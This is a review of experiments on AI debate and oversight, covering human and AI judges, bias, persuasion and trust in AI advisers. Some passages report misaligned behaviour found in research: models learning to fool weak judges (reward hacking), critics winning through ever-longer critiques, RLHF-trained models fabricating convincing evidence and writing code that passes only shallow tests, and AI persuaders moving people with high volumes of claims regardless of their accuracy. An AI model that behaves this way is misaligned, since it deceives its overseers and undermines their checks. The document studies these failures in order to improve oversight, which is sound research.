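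Letting the human judges question the debaters during the debate made no difference to their accuracy, perhaps because the debaters were already quoting what they could find. The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. In debates where judges could not ask questions, discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the debated questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

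Khan and colleagues also varied the skill of the debaters, this time with AI judges. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. An adviser has no opponent, and making it more persuasive mainly improved its defence of wrong answers. These results are encouraging for debate between very capable systems, but they come from debates about stories that always contained quotable evidence for the right answer.

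### Missing facts and missing understanding

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information asymmetry, in which the debaters have evidence that the judge cannot see. Parrish and colleagues let their judges look for the evidence themselves, but only briefly. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better.

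An information asymmetry leaves a judge without certain facts, which a debater can supply by quoting them. All the judges in these experiments could follow an ordinary story, so once a debater had shown them the right sentences, they could work out what those meant for the question. Judges who lack expertise often can't work out what the evidence means. In the arthritis dispute, a debater can quote a trial report to show that the trial followed its patients for twelve weeks, but a layperson can't tell from the report whether that is long enough to detect heart attacks. Quoting a textbook might help, but the judge then has to decide whether the textbook's rule applies to this drug.

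Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judges "only in access to information", and that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was true. Stronger models may also have information for which they cannot cite a source. Michael and colleagues express a similar reservation about gaps in reasoning, and point out that their judges started with no strong opinion on the questions, unlike the lay judges of COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

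In two pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, researchers at New York University tried to test the effect of a gap in understanding directly by having five people who could not program judge debates about code. All five had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would give. In each pilot they judged ten debates and ten consultancies, spread over four questions. They were right in eight of the ten debates in both pilots. In the consultancies, they were right in all ten in the first pilot and nine in the second.

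Debate therefore did worse, but the project's author does not count this as evidence against it. The AI systems argued for wrong answers so badly that a lone adviser could hardly fool anyone, so the pilots never created the problem debate is meant to solve. In one session, the function counted sentences beginning with "I", the input was "Hello world", and the adviser defended the wrong answer, 1, by citing the function's "abstract logic". Claude 3 Opus, the debater in the second pilot, refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The honest debaters also made mistakes on harder questions. The samples were tiny, and both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on the same question.

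The judges had a search engine but hardly used it. When they did, they sometimes searched for a variable's name because they couldn't tell which words belonged to the programming language and which the programmer had made up. Non-experts may not know what to look up, and a debate can only help with that if a debater tells them.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested non-experts on unfamiliar technologies, using no hidden text. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy.

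| Experiment | Human judges | What they could see besides the arguments | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowdworkers | Story for 90 seconds, snippets | 68–72% | – | 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16, chosen from 32 | Story for a limited time, snippets | 72% | – | 75% |
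| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Drawn from 19 participants | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | 21, chosen from 30 | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, two pilots | 5 non-programmers | The code, a search engine | 80%, 80% | 100%, 90% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 across five experiments | Nothing | 58% | 49% | 41% |

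The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to prove that hidden texts produced the high scores. For example, Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, while Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of theirs to start with a false belief about the topic. The baselines also differ. Recchia and colleagues say consultancy can bring out automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, so it is an easier baseline to beat than a judge working alone.

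### How large can the gap between judge and debater be?

If debate only worked when the judge was nearly as capable as the debaters, it would be of little use for overseeing systems that know far more than people do. The experiments with human judges don't show whether debate has this limit, because none varied how much the judges understood. Several teams have varied the gap in capability between judge and debaters by using AI models as judges, which are cheap enough to run on thousands of cases.

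Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the four judge models ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering alone. It did on tasks with a hidden article, although not as well as when it read the article itself. On the tasks without hidden material, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge gained little or nothing, and the small gains came from judges that were weaker than the debaters "but not too weak". The results on these tasks are a better guide to how a layperson would judge a scientific dispute than the 84% and 88%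 from the story experiments.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. A lone adviser was just as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training it on the judge's decisions would have reinforced its mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

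In Elasky and colleagues' five pairings, one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The researchers measured how well the critic and the judge could each tell right answers from wrong ones using macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying right answers and the other for identifying wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

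For wrong answers, precision (P) is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall (R) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. A judge that approves everything can be quite accurate if most answers are right, but its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

In the three pairings where the critic scored clearly higher than the judge, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, a rate that fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking of its own after receiving a critique.

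A critic can help only if they are better than the judge at telling right from wrong. Whether a critic who knows far more than the judge can still help may depend less on the size of that gap in knowledge than on whether the judge can check what the critic points out. For example, finding an input that makes a program fail can take great skill, but the judge only has to trace what the program does with that input. Many claims in medicine or safety research can't be checked so quickly, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result carries over to fields where no program can verify the answer.

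It is also unclear how much the back-and-forth matters. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges did just as well, so a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two advisers who argue for opposite answers but do not reply to each other. The judge, an AI model, answered questions from QuALITY. On the easier questions, it was right 82.5% of the time after a debate, 82.2% after double consultancy and 73.5% after an ordinary consultancy. On the harder ones, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones.

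Rebuttals may matter more in training, when a system has thousands of attempts to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge was a small model that could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems itself and was not updated during training. Without a critic, the model in training learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra rebuttal compensated for this.

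The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but made the critiques somewhat less clear. The same work discusses similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the system's solutions became more accurate but its critics learned to win with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues also cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

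These results only partly apply to people. A weak AI judge is usually a smaller model that is worse at nearly everything, whereas a layperson may reason very well but know nothing about, say, cardiology. AI judges have also learned from much of the same text as the debaters, so they may already know the answer or share the debaters' mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that training prepared their judges to answer questions rather than judge arguments.

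In experiments that tested both human and AI judges, people have generally done better with debate. Khan and colleagues' human judges beat their AI judges by 12 points after debates and by 24 after consultancies, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not most of the models they tried. Results with AI judges may therefore underestimate how accurate human judges would be. But people get tired, and none of the experiments with human judges trained debaters over many rounds to win those judges' approval, which is the kind of training that led to judge hacking with AI judges. The debaters in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were also far less capable than current models, so a lay judge today would face a wider capability gap than Khan and colleagues' judges did.

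### Experts and non-experts on the same debates

No published experiment appears to have shown the same debates to experts in the subject and to non-experts. Khan and colleagues compare "expert" and "non-expert" judges, but by "expert" they mean a judge who can read the story. The closest comparison is in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where judges who reported more experience of debates, or more familiarity with detective stories and puzzles, were no more accurate than the rest.

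Judges seem to differ in some general skill. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, workers who were accurate under one condition tended to be accurate under the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. Michael and colleagues' two best judges decided 36 debates between them without a mistake, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Each judge saw so few debates that some of this must be luck. We also can't learn much about expertise from these differences, since no one can be an expert on a story they haven't read.

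A proper comparison would need to measure at least the accuracy of experts and of non-experts, each with and without a debate. The OpenAI physics questions would suit it, with physicists as the experts, if some were hard enough for physicists to get wrong. If laypeople with a debate matched physicists working alone, an oversight scheme could exclude experts with conflicts of interest and lose little accuracy. But if debates helped physicists just as much as laypeople, excluding the physicists would reduce accuracy by as much as it would without debates.

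It would also matter how much debate improves lay judges' accuracy. In the bias-and-noise model, a single unbiased judge was more accurate than the biased expert only if the judge's noise was below about 1.28. The lay judges in that example started with a noise of 2, and the experiments so far do not show whether a debate on a technical question would reduce it that much.

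## Can a debate correct a judge's prior beliefs?

Many judges of real disputes would start with a firm opinion, unlike the judges in the story experiments. In the main experiment on such judges, debate was better than a lone adviser at keeping judges from abandoning correct answers, but no better at getting them to correct wrong ones.

### When a belief becomes a bias

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a prior belief should count:

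odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the cardiologist in the arthritis example puts the odds that the drug is dangerous at 3 to 1. A new trial produces a result that is six times more likely if the drug is safe than if it is dangerous, so the ratio is 1/6. The cardiologist's odds fall to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. A colleague who started at even odds would end at a probability of about one in seven. They still disagree on the probability, but both now think the drug is probably safe.

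Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and discount information that doesn't. If the cardiologist looks for flaws in the trial only because of its result, and treats the ratio as 1/2, the odds stay at 1.5 and the verdict goes against the drug.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's answer. Someone who knows that a system is right 75% of the time should start with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, but they become biased when they stop looking for its mistakes. Confirmation bias can then add to the problem, because a judge who has adopted the machine's answer favours evidence that supports it, as with any other belief.

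Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge of a debate as someone who has no prior belief about the question and doesn't know which side the AI system favours. Such people are rare on questions that matter. Most adults have some view on vaccines, and anyone hired to evaluate an advanced AI system probably assumes that it is very capable. They could easily go on to assume that it can be trusted with the task. The judge's employer may also want a favourable verdict. Even the biologist who has never thought about the arthritis drug may believe that AI systems are usually right about medicine.

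### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks.

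Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating, then answered again after three rounds with GPT-4o. In a debate, GPT-4o played both debaters, while in a consultancy it argued for an answer chosen at random. The AI systems could cite web pages, including unreliable ones. Judges could question the AI systems but could not read the pages. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

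Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the session counts, separate changes of mind toward the correct answer from changes away from it.

| Judges | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
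| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 25% | 49% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy comes almost entirely from judges keeping answers that were already correct. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all their debates and 22.9% of all their consultancies, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Judges who started out wrong changed their minds about equally often with either method. In a consultancy, a lone adviser who had the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who started out wrong, far more than a debate did, but judges had no way of knowing which advisers were right.

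Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The sceptics' pattern of changes between right and wrong answers also did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.39).

In consultancy, a lone adviser misled mainstream judges more often than sceptics. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer against a judge who had the right one, mainstream judges gave way in 61% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Perhaps the sceptics distrusted confident claims about COVID-19 from any source, including a machine. The difference between the groups is uncertain, however. In an analysis that allowed for each person having judged several claims, the odds of a correct verdict after consultancy were 0.70 times as high for mainstream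 judges as for sceptics, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.11). The test of whether debate narrowed the gap was not significant either (p = 0.13).

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with an adviser often triggered resistance, but their own counts suggest that judges gave way more often than they resisted. Judges switched in about 60% of the 223 sessions in which the adviser contradicted their first answer, which is a high rate for people selected for their strong views.

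One reason may be that a judge's general outlook on COVID-19 is a poor guide to what they believe about a specific claim. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges. For example, someone who believes in masks may reject the true claim about cloth masks because it sounds like an attack on masks, while a sceptic may accept it for the same reason. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about beliefs that directly concern the disputed point, like the cardiologist's belief about the drug.

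The judges' initial confidence also mattered. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they held strongly. Consultancy corrected 42% of the strongly held ones, though the difference from debate was not significant (p = 0.29).

Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

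(p − o)²

where p is the judge's stated confidence as a probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After talking to a lone adviser, then, judges' confidence was less informative than a row of 50% ratings would have been.

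The comparison between consultancy and debate has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of the 10-point gap may therefore be due to selection and practice. The debate judges' accuracy before hearing the arguments was less than two points higher, but thoughtful people might differ from others more in how they respond to an argument than in what they already know. Carro and colleagues avoided the practice effect by giving each judge a single session, and still found a gain from debate.

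### When the adviser is usually right

An adviser who is wrong half the time is a convenient test, but people who use capable AI systems get answers that are mostly right. Rahman and colleagues' counts give an idea of how much this matters. Their judges ended up correct in 84% of consultancies with a right adviser and 37% of those with a wrong one. If the adviser is right with probability r, and judges respond as they did in the experiment, their accuracy after a consultancy is

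0.37 + 0.47r

Accuracy after a consultancy reaches debate's 70% when the adviser's reliability, r, is about 0.7. With a more reliable adviser, the same judges would have been more accurate after a consultancy than after a debate. But they would still have missed most of the adviser's mistakes, which oversight is meant to catch.

Recchia and colleagues tested judges in this more realistic position. They told the judges that the AI system was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored 75%. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks.

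In the smaller of their two studies, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with the model. Half could first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a single-turn debate. The researchers hoped the arguments would reduce confirmation bias, as having to consider the opposite view tends to do.

The arguments did not significantly raise judges' accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's own 75%. But judges who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating, but the result fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that hearing both sides protects judges from a mistaken adviser.

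Each judge had one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 judges got that question right. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations to see how they did it. In 20 conversations, the model had changed its mind and argued for the correct answer. In 40, the judge had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. Catching contradictions would be of little use against a system that was consistently wrong or lied well.

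For the larger study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The judges gave a probability for each question before seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, again after reading them, and a third time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the judges also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The suggestions made no overall difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

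After their research, judges were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another found a legal question hard to follow and leaned towards the AI's answer because they thought AI was usually correct.

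That reasoning is partly sound. A judge who searches for problems with an answer and finds none should trust it a little more, so growing confidence in a single wrong answer doesn't prove bias. Across many wrong answers, though, judges who weigh evidence properly should find more against them than for them, so average confidence should have fallen, but it rose. Twelve wrong answers is a small number, and whatever misled GPT-4 on those questions may also have misled people searching the web. Still, we would expect this result from confirmation bias. It also appeared among the 39 judges in a second wave, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

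Ten other people answered the questions with a search engine and no AI help. They averaged 73%, so reading GPT-4's answer first had barely improved the other judges' scores. The two best of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 judges who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group but only 4 to 6 points among the judges who saw GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an AI system's answer pulls judges towards the same verdicts. If so, averaging the verdicts of several judges would help less when they have all seen that answer.

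Neither study tested a full, multi-turn debate. But when their work appeared at a conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. In the story experiments, the advisers did not choose their own answers.

### What judges already knew

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did better with a model's help than either they or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why. On the specialised exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examining the model had exposed its mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in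 a replication with a stronger model, but not on the questions about short stories.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often followed a simple rule, which was to answer the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a judge knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right with probability m whether or not the judge knows the answer. The pair's accuracy is then

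k + (1 − k)m

which beats the model alone by k(1 − m). If the judge knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 60% right, the gain is 12 percentage points. Against a model that gets 95% right, the same judge adds only 1.5 points. At no stage does the judge detect a mistake about something they didn't already know.

The transcripts don't prove that participants followed this rule. People may also talk longer when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often anyway. But the rule would explain why the pattern was missing for the short stories, where nobody could know the answer in advance. It also means that an oversight method can look effective in an experiment when the good results actually come from the judges' own expertise. To guard against this, researchers need to record what each judge believes before the session, as Rahman and colleagues did.

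### Choosing judges with their beliefs in mind

An organiser who chooses judges with no opinion on the question may still get judges who favour the AI system. Most of Recchia and colleagues' judges were close to having no opinion. In the smaller study, they initially gave the model's answer a probability of about 53%, but after chatting with the model they gave it 81%. They had no opinion about surgery, but they had a belief about the system itself and nothing to set against it, so they were not neutral between the system and its critics. Judges without opinions therefore need some protection from the system's answer, and an opposing debater may provide it.

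Asking candidates how sure they are may be more useful than asking which side they are on. Among Rahman and colleagues' debate judges, those who began with low confidence ended up right 77% of the time, compared with 71% for those who began with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was not significant. However, screening out confident people would exclude many experts, because knowing the answer also makes people confident. Organisers would need to check whether a candidate's confidence is justified, perhaps with practice questions that have known answers.

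Another option is to recruit equal numbers of judges from each side. Their biases cancel out only if the two groups make opposite mistakes on the same questions. Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate after a debate, but that doesn't show that their mistakes were opposite. Balancing also takes a lot of work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed nearly ten people for each judge they used, and covering many topics would require finding out people's views on each one, because a panel balanced on COVID-19 could still lean one way on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

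Hiding which answer the AI system favours has more direct support. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with varying amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only about 60% of the time. On the same sentences, people who worked alone were right 69% of the time, and people who saw only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73% of the time. The people who saw this evidence did better than unaided people when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong.

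Showing people the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy further when the verdict was right, to as much as 86%. But it made them significantly less accurate than unaided judges when the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing opposing arguments, similar to a one-turn debate, neither helped nor harmed accuracy, and Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored them. The benefit of showing evidence alone disappeared in a later round, when participants had more practice. In that round, showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together lowered overall accuracy.

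Replacing people with AI judges would not remove the need to hide such cues. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a false note attributed to an authority before the judges assessed another system's work. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judges would otherwise have got right, even though they had used tools to check the work and collected decisive evidence.

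How well an organiser can hide the system's answer depends on the scheme. In a rating scheme, the judge compares two unlabelled replies, so there may be nothing to hide. In a debate, nobody needs to tell the judge which answer the system would have given by itself, but the judge may guess it. In an example from Recchia and colleagues, the judge has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals, so the judge already knows the model's answer.

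Auditors have to read the company's conclusion at some point, because it is what they are examining, but they could study the evidence first. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI system's advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. Recchia and colleagues' judges also committed to a probability first, but before they had looked at any evidence, and they still drifted towards the system's wrong answers. An auditor who examines the evidence and writes down a provisional finding before opening the company's report would have a firmer basis for disagreeing with it.

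## What besides the truth sways judges, and does expertise protect them?

Even judges who don't know which answer an AI system favours may be persuaded by a long, technical or confident argument that is wrong. Expertise should help, because people who know a subject have less need to go by how an argument sounds. In studies so far, it has kept court judges' political values out of their legal rulings, but there is little evidence that it protects people more widely.

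### Ways to tilt a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University had AI systems debate four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judge never saw. The researchers then had one side's later speeches rewritten to use one of four techniques. With anchoring, the debater kept returning to the facts from its opening statement and built the rest of its case around them. With fallacies, it relied on faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible. The other two were extra length and jargon, meaning legal or forensic language that added no information.

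The right side used the technique in half of the rewritten debates and the wrong side in the other half. With the four originals, this made 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one. The researchers modelled the probability that a judge picks the first speaker as

σ(α + βX)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and X is 1 if the first speaker uses a technique, −1 if the second speaker does and 0 if neither does. With the fitted values of α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, the first speaker wins 69.3% of debates when using a technique and 52.0% when the opponent uses one. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average gain from using a technique (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

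The gain is less even in the raw figures. The first speaker won 71% of the original debates, 67% of the debates in which it used a technique, and 50% of the debates in which its opponent used one. The techniques may therefore have helped only the second speaker, but just 72 people judged the original debates, too few to be sure.

The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was significant on its own. The longer speeches also differed in substance, because they contained an extra supporting reason that a judge may fairly give some weight.

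The researchers also picked debates in which the technique was likely to work. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the side using the technique and none switched away from that side. The results therefore show that these techniques can sway people in a debate, but not how often they would. Still, a debater trained to win would make much the same selection, since training reinforces whatever works.

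Speaking first may matter more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the researchers never changed the speaking order within a story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

Few judges noticed the techniques. Afterwards, 55% of those who judged a rewritten debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who judged an original. Only 30% could say which side had used a technique. Those who could picked that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate, because the side using the technique was right half the time and distrusting it then led to the wrong verdict.

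Attention to inconsistencies may be a better defence. Of the judges who explained their verdict on a rewritten debate, eight had relied on a contradiction in someone's story or testimony. Two of those eight sided with the debater using the technique, compared with 119 of the other 188. But eight people are very few, and all of them had judged the easiest of the four stories. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, but they sided with the debater using the technique in 69% of cases.

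### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The debaters in that experiment used these techniques because the researchers told them to. An earlier experiment was meant to show that training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone asking for it (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to score well with an automated stand-in for human judges, then had people check the models' answers from before and after the training.

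In one part, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, with the story in front of them. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of the answers from before training and 65% of those from after. With a second version of the training, the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 70%. The trained models were barely more accurate, but they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

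In the other part, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs before the model was trained and 48% afterwards. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues had noticed that such evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Many of the resulting programs passed the students' tests but failed harder ones. The code was also more tangled, which made mistakes difficult to find by reading. Although the students spent slightly longer on these programs, nine of the ten made more errors.

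In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws in the training. The software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never received the stories at all. Because correct answers hardly helped the model earn a reward, it learned to give answers that sounded right. In the programming task, the software cut short about a third of the problems. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one version of the story task and did not repeat the tests with people.

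The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. But once the misleading answers existed, people still accepted many more of them, including the programmers, who were working in a field they knew and had tools for checking.

### Persuasion by volume

An AI system may not need any special technique to persuade people if it can say more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

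Randomly recruited people shifted opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Professional canvassers shifted them by 6.9 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants by 7.2. Fifty-six elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points on topics they had chosen and been paid to research for about eight hours. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, and none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

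Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI system normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When it had to match their message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

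The restriction also cut the AI system's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so making more claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

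These results don't prove that the participants reasoned badly. Someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear one that matters to them, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing more reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues also could not test whether the conversations left people further from the truth, because political opinions can't be checked against known correct answers. But people who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones would also have trouble judging a factual dispute.

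In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 7 pence more. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a judge usually gives the verdict soon after hearing the arguments.

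The persuaders had no opponent, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides can produce claims at the same rate, but the judge then has twice as many to check. Limiting length and speed is one precaution, and word limits did stop the runaway critiques in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. However, an honest debater may need more room to explain why a simple answer is wrong.

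### Advisers with a bad record

A judge who works with the same AI system for weeks might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, the first three with psychology students. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer.

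Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence beforehand | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right so far | Right half of the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
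| 2, AI | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants who learned the correct answers became more wary of a bad adviser, but not wary enough. In the first experiment, those who had just watched the adviser get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer on a question they were unsure about.

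When participants weren't shown the correct answers, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The third experiment was the hardest test, because every participant began the last conversation very sure of a correct answer, and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. Among those who had already received four wrong answers from the adviser without learning they were wrong, nearly half gave up their correct answer. A message stating the adviser's answer, with no discussion, persuaded only 16% of participants in the same position.

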